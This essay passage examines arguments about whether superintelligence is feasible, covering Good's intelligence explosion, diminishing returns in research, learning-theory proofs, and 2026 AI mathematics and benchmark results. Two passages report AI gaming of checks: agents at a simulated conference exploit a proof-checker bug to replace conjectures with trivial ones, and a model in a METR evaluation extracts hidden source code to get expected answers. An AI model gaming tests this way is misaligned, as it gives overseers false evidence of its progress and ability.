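Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much natural selection acts on traits other than intelligence, such as immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it often selects against intelligence because brains use a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but that they have no good way to tell which.

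AI developers don't need to rerun evolution, however. Natural selection gets very little information from an animal's whole life, mainly how many offspring it left. When developers train a neural network, they can use each batch of examples to calculate how to adjust every parameter. This search is much more efficient, at least for abilities that they can test with examples. But the evidence for that comes from engineering, and as Shulman and Bostrom note, someone who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the argument from evolution. Evolution also provides no example of intelligence beyond the human level.

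### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's full argument is meant to reach superintelligence. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than anyone alive, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He then argues:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow within decades.
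3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow within decades.

Each premise includes the condition that no "defeater" intervenes. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a loss of interest or a ban. The argument would be trivial if everything that could prevent superintelligence counted as a defeater. If designers tried their best and failed because the problem was too hard, that would not count, and Chalmers would be wrong.

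Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacles to superintelligence are motivational, meaning that people or machines choose not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent AI, because another country might then build it first. A ban would matter for forecasts, but it wouldn't make superintelligence infeasible.

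Chalmers supports his first premise with evolution and the possibility of simulating a brain. This support faces the limits on the existence proof already described. His second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce cleverer children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a more accurate simulation of an ordinary brain wouldn't be more intelligent than that brain. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

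People sometimes give a worse argument for the same premise. They argue that because the brains of the least and most intelligent people have nearly the same design, a machine as clever as the least intelligent person would need only a small change to overtake the most intelligent. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, compares human variation to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. An afternoon's work might make one of those cars extremely fast, because nearly all the design work is already done, but someone who has just built their first slow car may still be far from building a fast one. Human differences may likewise come largely from harmful mutations in a shared design, in which case they are weak evidence of how hard it is to improve that design.

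Chalmers himself avoids this mistake, because his argument is about the method that produces AI. It would also be an odd coincidence if a method improved steadily up to the human level and then stopped there, though less odd if the method worked by imitating people.

### Good's argument and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers's third premise is based on an argument I. J. Good made in 1965. Good claimed that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that the new machine could design one better still, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

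Chalmers makes the reasoning explicit. Suppose each system can create a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed proportion. If the proportion is 10 per cent and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ ≈ 107. But this works only if the gains don't shrink. If the first gain is 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, then

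1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

and no number of generations will get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Good's observation that a better designer can design a better machine is true in both cases, so it isn't enough to establish an explosion. Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

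He offers little evidence for it. His main example is that Alan Turing's abilities were not so far above an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example looks weaker when we consider the whole field, because Alonzo Church reached equivalent results at about the same time, and Konrad Zuse had built a programmable computer in Berlin by 1941, apparently without knowing of Turing's work. One person can achieve far more than another and still make only a modest difference to how fast technology improves.

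The phrase "10 per cent more intelligent" also has no agreed meaning. Chalmers admits that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence can fail on another, so he restates his without relying on the concept of intelligence. The new version requires only an ability that makes whoever or whatever has it better at creating systems with more of that ability, and that tends to increase along with other abilities we care about. Programming is a plausible candidate, since better programmers might write better programming systems. Those systems might not be better scientists or negotiators themselves, but Chalmers suggests that they could at least create other systems that were.

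People can test programming ability, which is an advantage of this version, but it still assumes that the gains don't shrink. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers recounts how a teacher in one of his audiences challenged this assumption by imagining a "superteacher" better than all existing teachers. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a teaching explosion would follow. Nobody expects this to happen, presumably because pupils' brains limit how much any teacher can improve them. Chalmers replies that the design of AI may differ in this respect. It probably does, since engineers can change a machine's design in a way that teachers can't change a pupil's brain, but the parody shows that Good's reasoning isn't enough without facts about the particular field.

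### How Chalmers answered his critics

Chalmers, replying to 26 commentaries on his article, was mildly disappointed that none focused on the proportionality thesis. The computer scientist Drew McDermott came close when he objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions require each gain to be at least a fixed size. This makes his argument valid, but it doesn't show that real gains would be that large, which was McDermott's worry. Chalmers says he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible, though he would be very surprised if evolution had come close to the limit.

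The philosopher Jesse Prinz made a stranger argument. If civilisations tend to produce superintelligence, then superintelligent beings have probably run huge numbers of simulated worlds, and we are probably in one. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we built something that threatened them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators. Prinz's argument also gives no reason to think superintelligence is infeasible, since the beings who destroy us would have to be superintelligent themselves. Prinz also mentioned disease, environmental destruction and war, which are more realistic, but these are defeaters, and Chalmers's conclusion already allows for them.

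Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, claimed that designing a system more intelligent than a person would require complete knowledge of oneself and a complete psychology. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might produce such a system by a route quite different from the one that produced us. He was right about how developers would work, since they train language models without understanding most of what goes on inside them. People can therefore build systems with some mental abilities without knowing how minds work.

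### Whether progress would slow down

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the hypothesis that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this requires very fast growth to continue for a long time, and that fast growth usually doesn't last. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite in 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts such growth in intelligence needs very strong evidence for it.

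He expects a slowdown partly because researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more work. He reports that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The paper found that keeping up that pace took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

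A simple model helps to show whether this would stop machines from improving themselves. Let *A* be the capability of AI systems, and suppose that the effort needed to improve them by 1 per cent grows in proportion to *A*^*β*. A larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If AI systems do all the research, and the effort they can put in grows in proportion to *A*, then

d*A*/d*t* = *c A*^(2 − *β*),

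where *c* is a constant. If *β* is less than 1, growth speeds up, as Good expected. If *β* is exactly 1, capability grows by a constant percentage each year. If *β* is more than 1, percentage growth gets slower and slower, but capability still eventually passes any given level. So in this model, ideas getting harder to find can slow progress but never stop it. The slowdown could be so severe that the difference hardly mattered, however. With a *β* of 11, each doubling would eventually take about a thousand times as long as the one before.

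The figures for Moore's law imply a low *β*. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors by about three million. If the effort needed rose only eighteenfold, *β* is about 0.2. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet with *β* this low, growth would accelerate if chips could do the research themselves. Drug discovery looks much less promising. Nobody knows *β* for intelligence, partly because, as Thorstad rightly objects, it isn't clear what it would mean to call a chip with three million times as many transistors three million times as intelligent.

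Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Universities need many years to train eighteen times as many human researchers. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers after a little more than a year, at the same cost. They therefore expect that the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor obstacle, provided AI progress lasts long enough to produce useful artificial researchers. AI systems already do part of AI research.

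But this comparison is too favourable to machines. The growth in compute depends partly on research that is getting harder. More researchers also need more experiments, which use the same chips. Genewein and colleagues accept that their argument covers only the thinking involved in research. Even so, the evidence on research productivity supports a slowdown rather than a stop. Thorstad makes a strong case against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion, but he doesn't claim to show that one is physically impossible. People could also build a superintelligence slowly, without an explosion.

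### A claimed proof that learning cannot work

Each step can get harder and still be possible. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues make a much stronger claim. They say they have proved that building a system with human-like intelligence by learning from data is computationally intractable. If they are right, the computing needed would grow so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could do it. In a talk abstract on the Society for Mathematical Psychology's website, van Rooij says that any AI systems created in the short run are therefore "at best decoys".

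The theorem concerns a problem they call AI-by-Learning. An engineer receives examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation *s* with what a person did in it. Her task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*.

Here *B* is the set of all available behaviours, *B*ₛ is the set of those that would pass as human in situation *s*, and *ε* is a small margin. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would pass, a program that chose at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time, and the engineer's program has to do slightly better. Her method doesn't need to find such a program every time. Van Rooij and colleagues make these conditions easy so that if the engineer fails under them, she would surely fail at the real task.

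They then use a problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. Given a supply of data in which each item is labelled 0 or 1, the problem is to tell whether some short program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If the engineer had an efficient method for AI-by-Learning, she could apply it to this data and test the resulting program on new items. If the program beat chance, she would know that the labels were predictable. Since no efficient method can solve the known problem, she can't have one for AI-by-Learning either.

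Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the proof mistakenly requires the engineer's method to work on data from *any* source that a computer can efficiently sample, when it only needs to work on human behaviour. A method could fail on some of those sources and still work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to reflect the rules of chess.

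Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The summary of the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024) includes the condition that there are no "additional assumptions on the class of models". Real learning systems have such assumptions built in, so the theorem has much the same weakness as attempts to use the no-free-lunch theorems against superintelligence.

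Defenders of the proof could say that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including a hash function, so human behaviour includes some patterns that no machine could learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people would do such calculations on paper, and that learning may become much easier if the data includes their working. Without the working, the task is hard for an uninteresting reason, like predicting messages in a code whose key is secret, which people can't do either. A machine that needed to calculate a hash could also use the published program.

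If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would rule out this route to AI, though perhaps not others. As it stands, it gives no reason to expect even a delay. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is efficiently learnable, since nobody has proved that.

### Concepts that people don't have

A system might learn everything in its training data and still go no further than people have. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. Today's systems learn mainly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and electromagnetism. Perhaps they can combine these concepts faster than any person but can't form new ones from raw observations.

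They ask what a modern system would do if its training data contained only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a system could reason its way to general relativity. That is plausible, but no person from that time could have done it either. People needed centuries of observations and experiments, and a fair comparison would give the machine the same opportunity. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, shows that a machine can discover good ideas without human examples. But it had two advantages that science doesn't offer, since the rules of a game are fixed and a computer can play millions of games in a day.

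If the barrier is real, it could stop any single system trained mostly on human writing from thinking much better than people, but it wouldn't prevent a large collective of fast systems from getting far more done with human concepts. Systems might also overcome the barrier by learning from the physical world. The wait for experimental results would then slow progress considerably but not end it.

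### Judging answers that nobody can check

Improving a system also requires some way to tell that it has improved. This is easy while people know the right answers, but much harder once a machine's answers are better than any expert's. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improving machines. It is also a gap in Good's argument, because a machine that can produce a better design still has to recognise that the design is better, or it may replace itself with something worse.

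A flawed test can do more harm than no test, because systems learn to exploit its flaws. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. The checker's results alone would have looked like rapid progress in mathematics.

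Fixing that bug would solve the problem for that experiment, because a sound checker can verify a proof that no mathematician could have found. Similarly, checking an input against a hash is easy even when finding one that matches is hopeless. Programs that have to pass tests are a partial example. In competitive games, nobody needs to judge the play, because two systems can play each other and the better one will usually win. In fields like these, machines can improve well beyond the human level without anyone understanding how they do it.

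It is much less clear how to judge a thirty-year economic policy or a theory about the causes of a war. Some evidence eventually emerges, but it comes slowly, and luck strongly affects it. Genewein and colleagues say that feedback is also rare when progress is measured by open-ended goals such as scientific discovery. Systems might transfer skills from fields where checking is easy, as a mathematician's training can help her reason about other things, but nobody knows how far this would go.

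The evaluation problem is therefore more likely to limit the range of fields in which a system is superhuman than how far it surpasses people in any one of them. It would probably only slow progress in fields where results eventually show who was right, but it could permanently stop progress in fields where they never do. A system that was superhuman at mathematics and engineering might remain no better than people at politics.

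## What the record of AI progress adds

The arguments from brains, physics and learning theory would be much the same if AI had made no progress since 1990. It has made a great deal, and people often cite all of it together as evidence for superintelligence. Some of that progress consists of things machines have done that no person had managed. These are observations and don't depend on any trend. Most of the rest is steady improvement on tasks that people can also do. Forecasters extend that improvement beyond the human range, where they have no data and no human performance to compare a machine with.

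### Superhuman play at Go

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. In the second game it made a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play had put the chance of a human making that move at about one in ten thousand. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. After three days it beat the version that had played Lee 100 games to nil, and DeepMind soon extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero.

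People have studied Go for more than two thousand years, and even the best of them still play far below what is possible. That shows a lot of headroom in one game, but it is weaker evidence of headroom in people's ability to learn, because AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in three days, more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet could accept all this and still hold that people are close to optimal at learning from little experience.

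A superhuman Go program also turned out to have weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won fourteen of fifteen games against KataGo, a program much stronger than any professional. He used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses, which was to slowly surround a large group of its stones. A decent human player would have seen the danger. DeepMind's standard for ASI requires a system to outperform people *reliably*, and playing well on average doesn't guarantee that.

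### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is much closer to science than Go is, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, which had been open for eighty years. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids flow, a smooth flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. A singularity is a point where a quantity such as speed becomes infinite. The question is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000.

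OpenAI also supplied the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that software can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the part of Lean that does the checking as old-fashioned software that applies a few logical axioms literally. A language model can't get a flawed proof past this software by making the argument sound plausible, though that might work on a tired human referee.

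But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to check that this is the right statement, and that any accompanying paper gives the same proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code and its Navier–Stokes paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

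The later results vary a great deal in how well anyone outside the companies has checked them:

| Announced in 2026 | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes flows can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid | Lean code probably correct, but differs from the paper |
| 6 October | 372 groups of results on open problems | Many proofs in Lean; mathematicians still assessing them |
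| 26 October | The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension; the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | OpenAI has released the output for experts to study |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory, part of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis | OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof |
| 20 November | Navier–Stokes flows can break down without an outside force | No outside confirmation by late November |
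| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | Lean experts have certified the proof |

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, is the most famous problem on the list. It concerns the points where a particular function equals zero, which determine how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean.

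The checks were unusually thorough. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, which experts had already vetted. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the Clay Institute had still not decided by early December whether to award the prize, because of difficulties with rules that predate AI.

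The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this is not a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Mathematicians may well want that from proofs, but a machine that finds a valid derivation has done something very difficult even if no one can follow it.

### How superhuman the proofs are

Outdoing thousands of mathematicians over 167 years is much harder than beating one Go champion. It also comes closer to the DeepMind bar, which compares an ASI with a large organisation of experts, although the mathematicians were never a coordinated team and most worked on other things. The proof came much sooner than good judges expected. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 for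 an AI-assisted proof. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's problems by the end of the year.

Claude had human help. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude then supplied key steps he doesn't yet fully understand. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it is correct, one person could prove the Riemann hypothesis unaided, and Claude's result would be better evidence of speed than of a new quality of thought.

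Nobody yet knows whether Claude's proof contains new concepts or only combines old ones, so it doesn't settle whether systems trained on human writing can get past the abstraction barrier. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says he found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He says people had toyed with these ideas but had perhaps lacked the "mental capacity to put together" so many. The ingredients of Claude's proof looked completely different to him at first glance. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of Claude's proof is new theory. Even combining old ideas on a scale that no person can manage would be a superhuman ability, similar to the advantage in memory that Towell expects machines to have.

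The October release is useful because it includes some information about failures. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. So the model produced nothing worth publishing on most of the problems, though a mathematician who made progress on one open problem in ten would be considered very successful. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model. Lean can't resolve his doubt, because it concerns how the model found the proofs.

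### Trends within the human range

Most measurements of AI progress use tasks that people can do. The best known comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then sees which tasks an AI system can complete. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, roughly according to

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* describes how steeply success falls, and *h* is the system's time horizon. A task of length *h* is one that the system completes half the time.

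METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, it gives at least 16 hours. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the time horizon doubled about eight times in three years, or once every four and a half months.

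Sixteen hours is also the limit of what METR can measure with these tasks, because the results of a system that completes almost all of them give little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. If *b* is 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon completes four-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about ten minutes, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that it can replace someone for two working days.

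Cheating also makes the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tasks. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models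 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the horizons exaggerate what AI systems can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. His criticism is strongest against people who assume that a 16-hour horizon on tidy tasks applies to all tasks. It is weaker evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the growth data cover only a few months at one company.

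The research organisation Epoch AI instead combines many tests into one scale, its Capabilities Index. The method assumes that a model of capability *C* gets a score of about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Models that never took the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models link them. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 167. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. But a point on this scale has no meaning outside the tests. A different scale could keep every model in the same order and turn steady progress into accelerating or slowing progress.

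Tests that are nearly impossible for AI systems tend to become nearly useless for measuring progress within a short time. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when Epoch introduced it in July 2025. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

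ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. With OpenAI's features, Astra also needed about half as many actions per level as people did. Because people can solve every game, a percentage score can't show that a machine is better than they are, but the number of actions can. The foundation warns that these closed, predictable games don't capture the complexity of the real world.

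New tests still produce low scores. In November, the best model scored 12 per cent on the test in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which covers fields from chip design to law. Such scores are weak evidence of a limit on AI progress, because test designers choose tasks that current models fail.

### How much of AI research AI does

AI companies also measure how much their systems help build better ones, which bears directly on Good's argument. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has achieved an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person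 a few days.

These figures are all self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the 26 per cent figure. Help Net Security pointed out that more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. People also still supervise the work, set the priorities and decide what to build, so AI can write most of the code without doing most of the research.

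METR carried out a partial outside check at Anthropic in the autumn. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI doing AI research probably explains most of the increase. If that is right, the feedback in Good's argument has begun. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the evidence on how long the feedback might last.

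### Whether the tests measure ability

Landgrebe and Smith, who use the theory of complex systems to argue that human-level AI is impossible, think rising benchmark scores mainly show that developers have become good at tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which the best systems scored close to 80 per cent. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this benchmark. Its auditors had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

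Contamination occurs when the answers to a test get into the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code that models are unlikely to have seen, leading systems scored about 23 per cent at its release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems are also longer and harder. They cite a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is consistently reliable. Other tests have different weaknesses. When models grade other models, they give longer answers higher scores, and on one public leaderboard companies privately tried many versions of a model and published only the best.

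This is good evidence against relying on any single score, but the errors don't all bias scores in the same direction. Many of the flawed SWE-bench problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. The auditors also chose problems that a model kept failing, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole set. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42 per cent of its problems, but they don't show whether the original scores were too high or too low.

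Unsolved problems avoid most of these difficulties. Their answers can't leak because nobody has found them, and a proof's length or confident tone doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts it. Contamination is still possible if a model has seen unpublished work. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, a mathematician working on Navier–Stokes suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his, which the company denies. But it is very hard to explain hundreds of new results this way, let alone 17 million lines of valid proof.

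Landgrebe and Smith predict that, when tested on fresh, held-out material, machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training. The Riemann proof is a very long sequence of that kind, so the prediction is wrong as stated. They could limit it to complex systems and exclude what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Mathematics and ARC's games are both logic systems. The weak results on judgement that METR reports fit this narrower position, but they fit other explanations just as well. For example, developers may find it harder to train systems on tasks where nobody can check the answers quickly.

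### Why a good fit can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose that the tests are sound and that capability has grown exponentially for years. It is tempting to conclude that no limit is near. To see why this doesn't follow, compare exponential growth with S-shaped growth, which starts the same way but levels off at a ceiling *K*. If both start at 1 and the exponential has reached *E*, the S-shaped curve has reached

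*S* = *K E* / (*E* + *K* − 1).

With a ceiling of 1,000, the two compare as follows:

| Exponential | S-shaped | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

The percentage by which the S-shaped curve falls short of the exponential always equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. If measurements are off by 20 per cent, nobody could tell the curves apart until growth had covered about a fifth of the distance to the ceiling. After two more doublings of the exponential, the S-shaped curve would be half as high as the exponential. At the pace of METR's time horizons, that would give about nine months' warning. An error that large is plausible, since METR's correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent.

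A trend that has fit an exponential for eight doublings could still flatten out at ten times today's level, at a million times, or not at all. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems usually becomes S-shaped, but say nobody knows at what point progress in AI slows when AI does the research. They add that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing used to train it, have been accurate over a limited range but sometimes break down.

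A flattening curve is just as hard to interpret. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 can't rise any further, but only because there are no problems left to solve on the test. A percentage score can't exceed 100, even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

METR's scale is also hard to extend beyond the human range, because it measures tasks by the time people need to do them. The DeepMind bar is 200,000 person-years of work on one problem. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 25 million times the 16-hour horizon, or about 25 more doublings, three times as many as METR has observed. No one could time twenty thousand experts on a set of ten-year projects to check whether the trend had held, and a team's project differs from one programmer's task in more than length.

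Cost trends are safer to extend because they concern things machines can already do. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to thirteenfold a year. If the underlying cost of computing falls only fourfold a year, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, so work of that kind could become cheap without any system becoming more capable. This is still an extrapolation, and harder problems may need larger models that use up the savings. But it supports the case for collective superintelligence without assuming that minds better than existing ones are possible.

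### What the other arguments gain

AI Impacts argued that people are not at the upper limit of ability, partly on the grounds that nobody knew of a reason to think they were. That argument is no longer needed for Go, because machines now play far better than the best human players. The evidence from mathematics is newer, and people contributed to some of the results, but it is much stronger than an absence of reasons. Neither the human brain nor evolution could provide this kind of evidence. The mathematics results are also relevant to feasibility, because people built these systems with existing methods.

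How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they doubted. By 2026, the record should have greatly surprised anyone who thought that systems trained on human work could never go beyond it, but not anyone who thought that machines would surpass people only where software can check the answers. This second pattern is what the evaluation problem would lead one to expect, and it also appears in METR's November results. Someone who expects superhuman ability to spread to every field can explain the same pattern by saying that the fields with quick feedback came first.

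More evidence of the same kind won't help us decide between the last two views. Both are consistent with AI proving another famous theorem or with another year of exponential growth on software tasks. We would learn much more if systems trained mainly on mathematics and code began to design experiments that METR's researchers found useful, or if they still couldn't after their time horizons on checkable tasks had grown a hundredfold.

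## What more intelligence cannot do

Even the best possible mind couldn't beat a perfect player at tic-tac-toe or send a message faster than light. Whether a superintelligence could do much more than people can is a separate question that needs evidence about particular tasks, though sceptics sometimes treat these limits as evidence that it couldn't. Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that a task can leave little room to improve on human performance either because it is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly or because it is so hard that no mind could do it well.

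### Pinball and the weather

Chaotic systems provide the clearest examples of tasks too hard for any mind. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger 2023) works through the simple case of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks at the top of a pinball table.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, side by side and a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, the paths meet it at slightly different angles and leave in directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*, where *R* is the disk's radius. If the next disk is a distance *L* away, the paths are by then at least

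(2*L*/*R*) × *d*

apart. Heninger takes *R* as 2 centimetres and *L* as 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by five. An uncertainty the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows after 12 bounces to

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 2.4 cm.

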